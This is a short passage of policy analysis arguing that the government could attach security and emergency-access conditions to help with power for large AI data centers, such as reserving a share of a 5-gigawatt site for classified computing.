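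The government can offer companies help getting electricity, and a company that badly needs it might accept conditions it would otherwise refuse. The American Security Project estimates that 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, and it calls power the biggest constraint.

IFP's main condition is security, but the government could also ask for emergency access. A right to use 4 percent of one 5-gigawatt site would cover all 100,000 accelerators in the Air Force's order. If the company built a separate secure hall and hired staff with clearances, the government could use that share for classified work. Neither ordinary cloud reservations nor most standby agreements could offer this.

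A shared site would make compulsion unnecessary for needs the government can foresee several years ahead, provided it secures its rights before it grants the permits and loans. It would not help with an emergency next year, because the power plants would take too long to build. Until such sites open, an agency that suddenly needs more classified computing will have to rely mainly on existing government machines and secure commercial sites.
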